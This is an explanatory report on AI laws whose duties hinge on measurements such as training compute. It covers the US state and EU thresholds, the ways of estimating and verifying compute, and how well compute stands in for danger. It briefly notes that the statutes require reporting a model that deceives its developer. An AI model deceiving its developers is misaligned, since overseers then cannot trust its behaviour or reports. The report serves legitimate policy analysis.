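# AI rules that depend on measurements nobody can yet make reliably

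## What such rules assume and what makes a measurement reliable

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place a duty on a company or public body only if certain facts about an AI system are established, such as how much computation went into training it, what it can do, whether it caused a certain kind of incident, or whether an organisation uses it. Checking whether a vehicle exceeds a bridge's weight limit is easy because weighbridges exist and everyone agrees on what a tonne is. But legislators have several times written AI duties before anyone had a settled definition, a tested method or an office with the staff to establish the facts.

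California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a convenient example (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Act gives each "large frontier developer" a duty to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The trigger, meaning the condition that brings this duty into force, is that a company has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Someone must therefore make two prerequisite measurements before applying the rule, a count of operations and a revenue figure. The consequence of failing in the duty is a civil penalty, capped at $1 million per violation according to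 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Revenue can be measured more reliably than the count of operations. Accountants have standard definitions of revenue, and auditors check the figure every year. The count of operations comes from the developer's own records, and no comparable profession inspects it. The duty itself also requires measurement, because the framework has to describe how the developer decides whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The Act leaves the developer to set the thresholds for that decision.

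### The laws and whom they cover

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, as the Act defines them, within 15 days of discovery.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate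 bill shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe it as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and the audits become compulsory only in 2028.

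The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on those whose models have "systemic risk", the Act's legal class for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Duties for AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment follow a separate timetable, which the EU changed in 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that the EU's rules cover a broader range of models, risks and harms than any US state law now in force.

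The US federal inventory duty, which is in force, applies to government users of AI, not developers. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required most federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and Congress put the duty into statute in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act.

### Measurement, proxy, validity, reliability, uncertainty

Measuring something means giving it a number or a category by a stated procedure, such as weighing flour on a kitchen scale. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what one cares about. Drinking laws, for example, use age as a proxy for maturity because a bartender can check a date of birth.

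Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale gives a valid measurement of weight but a poor one of fitness. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same thing agree. If one teacher gives an essay five out of ten and another gives it nine, their marking is unreliable. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, like a clock that is ten minutes fast and gives everyone in the room the same wrong time.

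Uncertainty is the range in which the true value probably lies. Police in many countries subtract a few kilometres per hour from a radar reading before they fine a driver, because the device may be slightly off. For a legal threshold, the size of the range matters less than whether it includes the threshold. Suppose an analyst estimates that a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, give or take 30 per cent. The range is then 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 11.7 × 10²⁵, so the analyst cannot tell whether the model crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the estimate were 3 × 10²⁶, the same percentage error would make no legal difference, because the whole range would be above the threshold.

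### From a vague idea to an instrument

"Dangerous capability" is harder to measure than a count of operations because nobody can observe it directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI resembles measuring ideology or democracy in social science, and they adapt a four-level scheme from political science. The first level is the background concept, the loose set of meanings people attach to a term. Researchers narrow this to a systematized concept, an explicit definition that specifies which observable things count and how to combine them. They use this definition to build instruments, such as scoring rules and guidelines for human markers, and then apply the instruments to data to produce measurements.

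Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, identify patterns of language that demean them (such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease), and plan to count each pattern in a system's output and add up the counts. They then decide who will do the counting, whether linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers, and write the instructions.

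The same steps apply to a phrase in a statute. One risk that SB 53 covers is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The phrase is much narrower than "dangerous capability", but it is not yet a systematized concept, because someone must still decide which expert is the standard, which stage of the work counts and how much a person could have found out without the model. One possible definition is the rise in the share of biology graduates who complete a given laboratory task when they have the model as well as a search engine. The instrument would then be a trial with two groups, a task protocol and a marking scheme, and the measurement would be a difference in percentage points. Another team might prefer to count the protocol steps that the model gets right by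 itself. Both definitions are defensible, but they could rank the same models differently.

Test designers often skip the middle step, according to Wallach and colleagues. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, start from a broad definition of a stereotype and leave crowdworkers to interpret it. Some scores on mathematics tests vary with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. Because an abstract concept has no answer key to check results against, Wallach and colleagues recommend gathering seven kinds of evidence of validity. Two come from inspecting whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable and whether they cover the important parts of the concept. Four are statistical and show whether the results agree with those of other sound instruments, do not track measures of different things,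 fit what researchers already know, and predict events outside the test. The seventh concerns the consequences of measuring.

The paper argues that a test can be valid for one use and not for another, so a test that a company built to guide its own release decisions may not be good enough to decide whether a legal duty applies. It also argues that defining what to measure separately from how to measure it lets legislators and others who cannot read a scoring script help decide what the script should count. It is a position paper that offers an argument and examples but no experiment, and its impact statement warns that better measurements will not necessarily improve how AI is regulated.

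### Four ways a prerequisite can be missing

A legislature that finds it cannot apply its own rule needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy.

- There may be no agreed definition. California, New York and Illinois all oblige developers to report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and none of the three statutes fixes how large an increase is material. Legislators or regulators could settle a good part of this by drafting.
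- There may be a definition and no valid instrument. Many policymakers want AI-generated content to carry a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, considered it unclear whether existing methods could achieve what policymakers wanted from them. More research is the only remedy here.
- The instrument may exist while the people who need it have no access to the thing they should measure. A developer can add up the operations in its own training run, whereas an outsider usually has to estimate them. SB 53 acknowledges the difficulty: each year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of who is covered, with an eye to making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Access calls for legal powers, or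 for technical means of inspection that do not expose trade secrets.
- There may be no body able to do the measuring. The Illinois audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and the auditor must show competence, including experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and have no financial interest in the developer. In finance such words refer to an established profession with examinations and rulebooks. For frontier models that profession is still forming, and the 2028 start date gives it some time.

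### Research on what is feasible

Lawyers and computer scientists began comparing legal demands with technical means before the American state laws existed. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) complained that computer scientists were proposing solutions that might be illegal and that lawyers were proposing rules that might be technically impossible. They assessed whether four common proposals were feasible: disclosure (developers reveal information), registration (they enter themselves or their models on an official list), licensing (they need permission first) and auditing (an outsider checks them). Licensing requires a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the article, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, estimated that setting these up would take months, if not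 years. Licensing could also burden small developers and entrench large ones. Many of the same concerns applied to the other three proposals, and the article recommended that governments consider feasibility when they design a rule.

Three of the four proposals have since become state law in some form. California and New York require disclosure. New York and Illinois will also forbid a large frontier developer to operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file, which amounts to registration. Illinois has added auditing. None of the three states requires a licence. The feasibility argument alone does not explain this pattern, because politics favoured the same outcome. CSIS recounts that mandatory outside evaluation of models met fierce opposition in New York and was dropped from the RAISE Act, and that California's legislators added a similar clause to SB 53 in July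 2025 and later removed it. The institutional gap has narrowed a little, since New York's Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, and large developers will pay its costs.

In a paper they revised in 2025, Reuel and colleagues arrange open technical problems in AI governance in a grid. One axis lists capacities that governance needs, including assessment, access, verification and operationalization (turning a legal goal into a technical requirement). The other lists the targets: data, compute, models and deployment. The problems they list as unsolved include reliable evaluations, verification of computing workloads and verifiable audits. The capacities correspond fairly well to missing definitions, instruments and access. The grid leaves out missing regulators because the paper covers only technical work, and Reuel and colleagues warn that solving every problem they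 list would not solve AI governance.

Access has improved since 2024, at least for the US government. CSIS reports that by mid-2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, although the federal framework for such access is voluntary. But in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) still list a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem among California's needs. They also give the best argument for legislating early, which is that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too soon, they may lock in ineffective rules, and if they wait, society stays exposed. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to produce the missing evidence, because it makes companies disclose what they measure and how. Whether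 that works depends on whether anyone outside the companies can check the disclosures.

### Evaluation provisions in twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest count so far of governments' testing requirements. It covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories that host no frontier developer, from Australia to the United Arab Emirates. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction with a fixed set of terms, accepted only primary texts, and recorded confirmed absences as well as findings. Language models helped extract much of the material, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. A provision counted as an evaluation provision only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check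 something and specified what.

The researchers found 136 such provisions in sixteen jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four apply to the company that built the model: Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act. The paper's abstract counts only the EU, perhaps because the Korean law addresses "AI business operators", which includes deployers as well as developers. Ninety of the 136 provisions provide for self-assessment, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party; some offer a choice and are counted in both groups.

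These figures describe texts, and the researchers did not observe what anyone does with those texts. The sample was not random and excludes the United States and China, so the proportions do not generalize worldwide. The researchers made one record per section of a document, so a long guideline can outweigh a short statute in the totals.

Most of the provisions name a kind of test but don't specify the benchmark, the threshold or what would count as failing. Only two of the 136 mention trials of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the sort of evidence that "expert-level assistance" seems to call for. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments in the wider dataset impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI. Eleven of the jurisdictions now have a body to do the testing, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

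## Counting the computation used to train a model

Of the measurements that AI rules depend on, training compute is the most like an ordinary physical measurement, such as the weight of a lorry. An AI model contains a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, computers repeatedly run data through the model, compare its output with a target and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. This process consists of arithmetic, mostly on numbers with a fractional part, and engineers call each addition or multiplication a floating-point operation (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations.

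Developers cannot measure this sum directly, so they estimate it. They also have to decide which of their computers' work counts as training, and most of the disagreement is about that decision. Whether a model with a large total is dangerous is a separate question.

### The thresholds and their wording

The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP of training computation, and a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model is "general-purpose" at all. The AI Act defines general-purpose models by their "significant generality" and gives no number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supplied one about two weeks before the duties began. Under the guidelines, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt.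 The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The draft for consultation had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The European Commission raised it to 10²³ because the examples below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. It justified the new threshold with eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters, which fit it loosely. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, below the threshold, while another with only 600 million took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. The Commission also lets other facts about a model override the threshold, so a model that can only transcribe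 speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP.

The American threshold comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, in which President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York adopted both the number and the phrase. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), New York's original bill covered only models whose compute had also cost more than $100 million.

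| Rule | Threshold | What goes into the count |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model (guidelines) | More than 10²³ FLOP | Operations that directly update the parameters |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk (Article 51) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | All work meant to raise the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data |
| EU, company that modifies another's model (guidelines) | More than a third of the original model's compute | The modification |
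| California and New York, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Synthetic data is training material that a model produced. The definitions in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in the New York State Senate bill do not mention synthetic data.

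### Estimating from the design and from the chips

The European Commission describes two methods. The first works from the model's architecture. For the usual kind of language model, the training compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, with repeats counted each time. The six has a simple origin. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

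For a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³), the formula gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Providers may use any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. The true count could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, on either side of the threshold. The Commission tells providers to compare the estimate itself with the threshold, not the top of the range, so this provider would not have to notify anyone yet. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the 30 per cent margin includes the threshold.

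The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the texts, but this seldom matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10²⁵. The error can be larger for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token, because P should include only those active parameters. If a model has 10¹² parameters and uses a tenth of them at a time, an outsider who knows only the advertised size will overestimate the computation tenfold.

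The second method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reached. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data and for one another. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

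If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, ran at full speed for 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 29 days, they would perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The count is 7.5 × 10²⁴ at 30 per cent utilisation, 10²⁵ at 40 per cent and 1.25 × 10²⁵ at 50 per cent. Language-model training typically reaches between 20 and 60 per cent, according to Erben and colleagues, a range over which the count varies by a factor of three. A developer can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders have to guess. The Commission, for example, assumed 50 per cent when it calculated two of its eight examples from published chip-hours.

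The two methods agree fairly well, but not well enough for a model close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published the necessary details, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. At that ratio, the lower estimate is 29 per cent below the higher, just within the Commission's margin, but the higher is 40 per cent above the lower, which is outside it. Developers with complete records should get closer agreement than this comparison of public data. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would lie about 18 per cent from each. The Commission instead asks for one estimate and a description of the method.

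### Which operations belong in the total

Both formulas require a decision about which computation to include. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions. Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test, which counts a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The two approaches agree on many cases but differ on some that could determine a model's legal class.

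**Synthetic data.** The AI Act's introductory text includes synthetic data generation in cumulative compute. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose the developer in the first example used another model of the same size to generate 10¹³ tokens and added the best tenth to its training data. Generating each token takes only the forward step, at two operations per parameter, so the tokens took 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That raises the total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over the threshold. If the developer could leave out the discarded tokens, the total would be 9.2 × 10²⁴ and the model would stay below the threshold.

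*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to this part of the draft on the grounds that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset and cannot isolate the compute behind the portion they do use. The Commission responded by counting the whole dataset, which removes the need to isolate a portion but makes the total larger. Erben and colleagues preferred to exclude synthetic data because developers can reuse it for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it, but they acknowledged that the Act's text suggests including it. The Commission does exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. Read literally, the exemption would let a developer lower its count by publishing its synthetic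 data.

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, needed about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were useful only for the version of the program that played them. The Commission's broad rule seems to count both too, although it excludes the training of separate "reward models" that score the attempts. The American statutes mention reinforcement learning but don't specify whether the attempts count or only the learning does.

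Counting the compute used after the main training run matters more for some models than for others. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as its main run. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, they put the share of all training after the main run at around 20 per cent. They say they probably would not have predicted this shift a year earlier.

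In distillation, a small "student" model can learn from the outputs of a larger "parent". The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, so a student trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays below the EU's threshold even if its parent took 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues' test counts the compute the parent uses to generate outputs during the student's training, which is usually much less than the compute used to train the parent.

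Developers sometimes merge several models by averaging their parameters or by building a new model out of them. The Commission counts the compute used to produce the parameters being combined. Erben and colleagues considered ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, joined into a mixture of experts. The sum is 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the figure the Commission's wording appears to require. But the combined model may be little more capable than its parts, so they suggested using the largest single figure, 10²⁵. They admitted that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in many slightly smaller models, but said they had no evidence of anyone doing so.

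**Discarded runs.** In the EU, computation does not count if its only benefit was to teach the developer's staff something. The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques and failed experiments with synthetic data. It also excludes safety tests, which measure a model without improving it. On this logic, a run that crashes and resumes from its last saved state counts in full, because the early work survives in the parameters. If the developer starts over instead, the abandoned run does not count. The American texts refer to "the original training run", which leaves open whether discarded runs count.

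Chips can store numbers at a precision of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles their speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Erben and colleagues report that, at the same count, a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16, which gives some support for this approach. But the hardware formula requires knowing which format the developer chose, because using the peak speed for the wrong format can double or halve the estimate.

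Computation at extremely low precision is harder to count. For BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula might fall to 0.16. In the first example, this would reduce 9 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²³. However, they derived the factor from the energy the design saves, which does not measure the number of operations. The EU's threshold also mentions only floating-point operations, so it is somewhat unclear how it applies to a model trained largely with whole numbers. The American phrase "integer or floating-point" covers both.

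These exceptions are hard to combine with the hardware method. Logs of chip use record all the work done on a chip but not which technique it was for, so a developer that wants to subtract the computation used for an excluded activity must either estimate it from the model's architecture or run that activity on separate machines. Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques for this reason, but the Commission's list has six exclusions.

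Both the industry comment and the study for the Joint Research Centre stated in 2025 that there was no standardised method for measuring training compute. The comment added that this could make different companies' figures hard to compare, and asked the EU to support international work on a standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, issued measurement guidance in 2024, and Erben and colleagues largely agree with it. The Commission's annex, from July 2025, is the most official of the three methods, but it falls short of a standard because it lets providers choose their own method and warns that its list of exclusions may change. Two careful developers could follow it and report noticeably different totals for the same model.

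### When another company modifies the model

Many companies adapt a model that someone else trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is equivalent to training all 10¹¹ parameters on another 5 trillion tokens, a third of the original data. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

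It chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered routine changes to large models and missed drastic changes to small ones. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is one too, and its new provider must assess and reduce those risks.

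The modifier may not know how much compute the original took. The industry comment noted that developers would disclose the figure to authorities but not to their customers. The Commission therefore added a fallback for modifiers who neither know the figure nor can estimate it. They use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. This can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier who knows the figure may use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵, ten times as much as one who doesn't.

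The draft also included a test that added the compute of the original model to that of the modification and compared the sum with 10²⁵ FLOP. The same comment objected that a small company could become responsible for systemic risk by making a minor change to a model just below the threshold. The final section on modifiers omits the test. Under the annex, however, providers should still count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, so a company that modifies a model of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP heavily enough to become its provider may still cross 10²⁵.

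California and New York have no one-third rule. Their definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for later modifications as well as the original training run. But the rules seem to exclude a company that makes only a small modification to a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, because a "frontier developer" must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

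### Forecasting the count before training

In the EU, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold or of learning that it will. Providers have to reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission at that point. Otherwise, it must keep tracking its actual and expected computation, including after release, since it may continue training the same model.

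The notification states the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains the method. Two figures suggest more precision than the rules require, because the rules allow an error of 30 per cent either way, which would put that model anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵. The provider can also argue at this point that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and impose a fine.

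Erben and colleagues tried to establish when a developer knows how much computation a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, the developer has an infrastructure plan and a rough idea of the model's size. It designs the architecture one to three months ahead and runs small trial models two to six weeks ahead. It commits the chips last, between a few days and two weeks before training according to their timetable, though their summary says three to four weeks. They recommend that developers notify the regulator at this stage, when the estimate is reliable and most of the computing has yet to happen. Because the model does not yet exist and nobody can test it, they also propose further reports when training ends and when the model is final. They based the timetable on limited public information and informal conversations with company employees, and they expect practice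 to vary.

It also assumes a distinct training run. Some developers may move towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and no single decision commits them to a total. Suppose a company releases a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adds 2 × 10²³ every month. The model will cross the threshold in the sixth month, even though the company never planned a large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty to notify should then begin when the company commits to a training schedule that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

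The American definitions also count planned compute, since a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started to train a model and intends to use enough compute. An intention is harder for an outsider to establish than a written forecast. According to AGORA's text of the Act, California's Department of Technology must consider in its yearly review of the definitions whether developers could determine their status earlier and more simply.

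### Checking the figure from outside

An inspector who wants to verify a declared total can compare the two methods. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from its architecture and its records show 10,000 chips running for 29 days, as in the second example. The utilisation would have to be 36 per cent, which is ordinary. If the records showed 20,000 chips for the same period, it would be 18 per cent, below the usual range. The provider might have run its chips inefficiently, used some of them for other work or left operations out of the count. The comparison cannot show which of these happened, but the inspector can ask the provider about each.

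An inspector needs the developer's documents to check a compute count. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must record the compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use, and supply these records on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for such models. According to the European Commission, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. A developer who estimates that an open model used just under 10²⁵ FLOP therefore does not have to prepare the records that would best show whether the estimate is right. California does not include training compute among the basic facts that a frontier developer must publish about each new model.

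Cloud companies could also estimate the computation used in a training run from their data on the size and duration of customers' jobs, without seeing the model or its training data. Erben and colleagues found that regulators might need new laws or voluntary cooperation to obtain this information, and that cloud companies might resist to protect their clients' confidentiality. If a developer trains a model on its own chips, no outside company has these records.

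Finding a run that nobody declared is harder, because the inspector has no figure to start from. Erben and colleagues list four approaches:

- Governments could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their clients under money-laundering rules.
- Regulators could keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners. This would show who is able to train a model above the threshold, though not who has done so.
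- Analysts could look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Distilled models would raise many false alarms, since they owe part of their ability to a parent whose training does not count.
- Employees of developers and cloud companies could report violations through protected channels. An insider may know of a run that leaves no trace in public.

Most of these measures would need international cooperation, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Erben and colleagues conclude that comprehensive verification is probably not feasible without new legal frameworks or international agreements. They say it is unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies or make them identify their customers. Until that changes, regulators can check the calculations of a developer that cooperates, but they have little chance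 of finding one that hides a training run.

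## Training compute as a substitute for measuring danger

Legislators are concerned with what an AI model could do, such as help someone build a biological weapon. They use training compute as a proxy because nobody can measure danger directly, least of all before a model exists. Even if developers counted compute exactly and regulators could check the figure, regulators would learn only how much arithmetic went into a model. The proxy's usefulness depends on how closely compute correlates with capability and harm, and that correlation has weakened since the EU and the United States chose their thresholds.

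### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the proxy in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Heim later co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues for the European Commission, so the two works are not independent.

The argument for using training compute as a proxy for danger starts from scaling laws. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the data, falls in a fairly regular way. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models are more useful to criminals, and more people rely on them, so their failures do more damage.

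Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Compute is therefore only an indirect measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler themselves call it "a very crude proxy". None of the three correlations is perfect, and the errors compound. If each correlation were 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation between capability and risk. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as compute increases, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and neither can be measured by examining the model.

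The case for using compute despite its flaws is mainly practical. A developer can estimate compute before training, so a regulator can require strong cybersecurity while the run is still in progress and the model is worth stealing. Test results would come too late for that. Compute is also hard to reduce just to avoid a rule, because with the same algorithms a smaller run produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without making it much less capable. Larger runs also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff costs. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies.

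They conclude that compute should serve only as an "initial filter". A company that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the site in detail only if it does. Duties should be cheaper to meet and more provisional when the measure that triggers them is cruder.

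Critics think compute is too unreliable even for deciding which models to test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker's judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had given too little attention to what a threshold is for. Their reply is convincing when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because the developer then pays for some tests, which show that the model is harmless. But a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested, so the tests cannot correct the mistake. Most of the technical changes since 2024 make this second kind of error more likely.

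In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the initial run, because scaling laws describe that run and because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute. The EU and the American states count later training as well, and developers now use far more compute for it. An exact count under these rules is therefore not quite the quantity that scaling laws connect with capability.

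### Why the same capability takes less computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated much faster at the top of this range than at the bottom. Take a capability that only a run of 10²⁶ operations can produce today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a developer will be able to reach the same capability with 10²⁵ operations after about two years and one month. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they will be able to do so in less than seven months. *The Closing Window* points out that a regulator who wants to keep catching such models must lower the threshold, and that the necessary computers may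 eventually become too small and numerous to monitor, with a single consumer graphics chip being enough in the extreme case.

Heim and Koessler expected this drift and thought it would be gradual. They also distinguished it from evasion, since a developer that uses a better algorithm is not trying to escape the law, but the developer's motive makes no difference to a regulator concerned with the danger.

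"Effective compute" adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms. It is probably a better guide to capability than the raw count, but the adjustment is very uncertain. Estimates of the correction factor over two years range from 9 to 3,600, so the adjusted count would lose the precision of the original.

Distillation weakens training compute as a proxy for danger more abruptly. The student model gets much of the benefit of its parent's training, so a compute count that leaves out the parent's training, as the EU's does, will make the student seem less capable than it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists reusing existing models among the ways developers can get comparable capabilities with less compute.

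### Improvements after training

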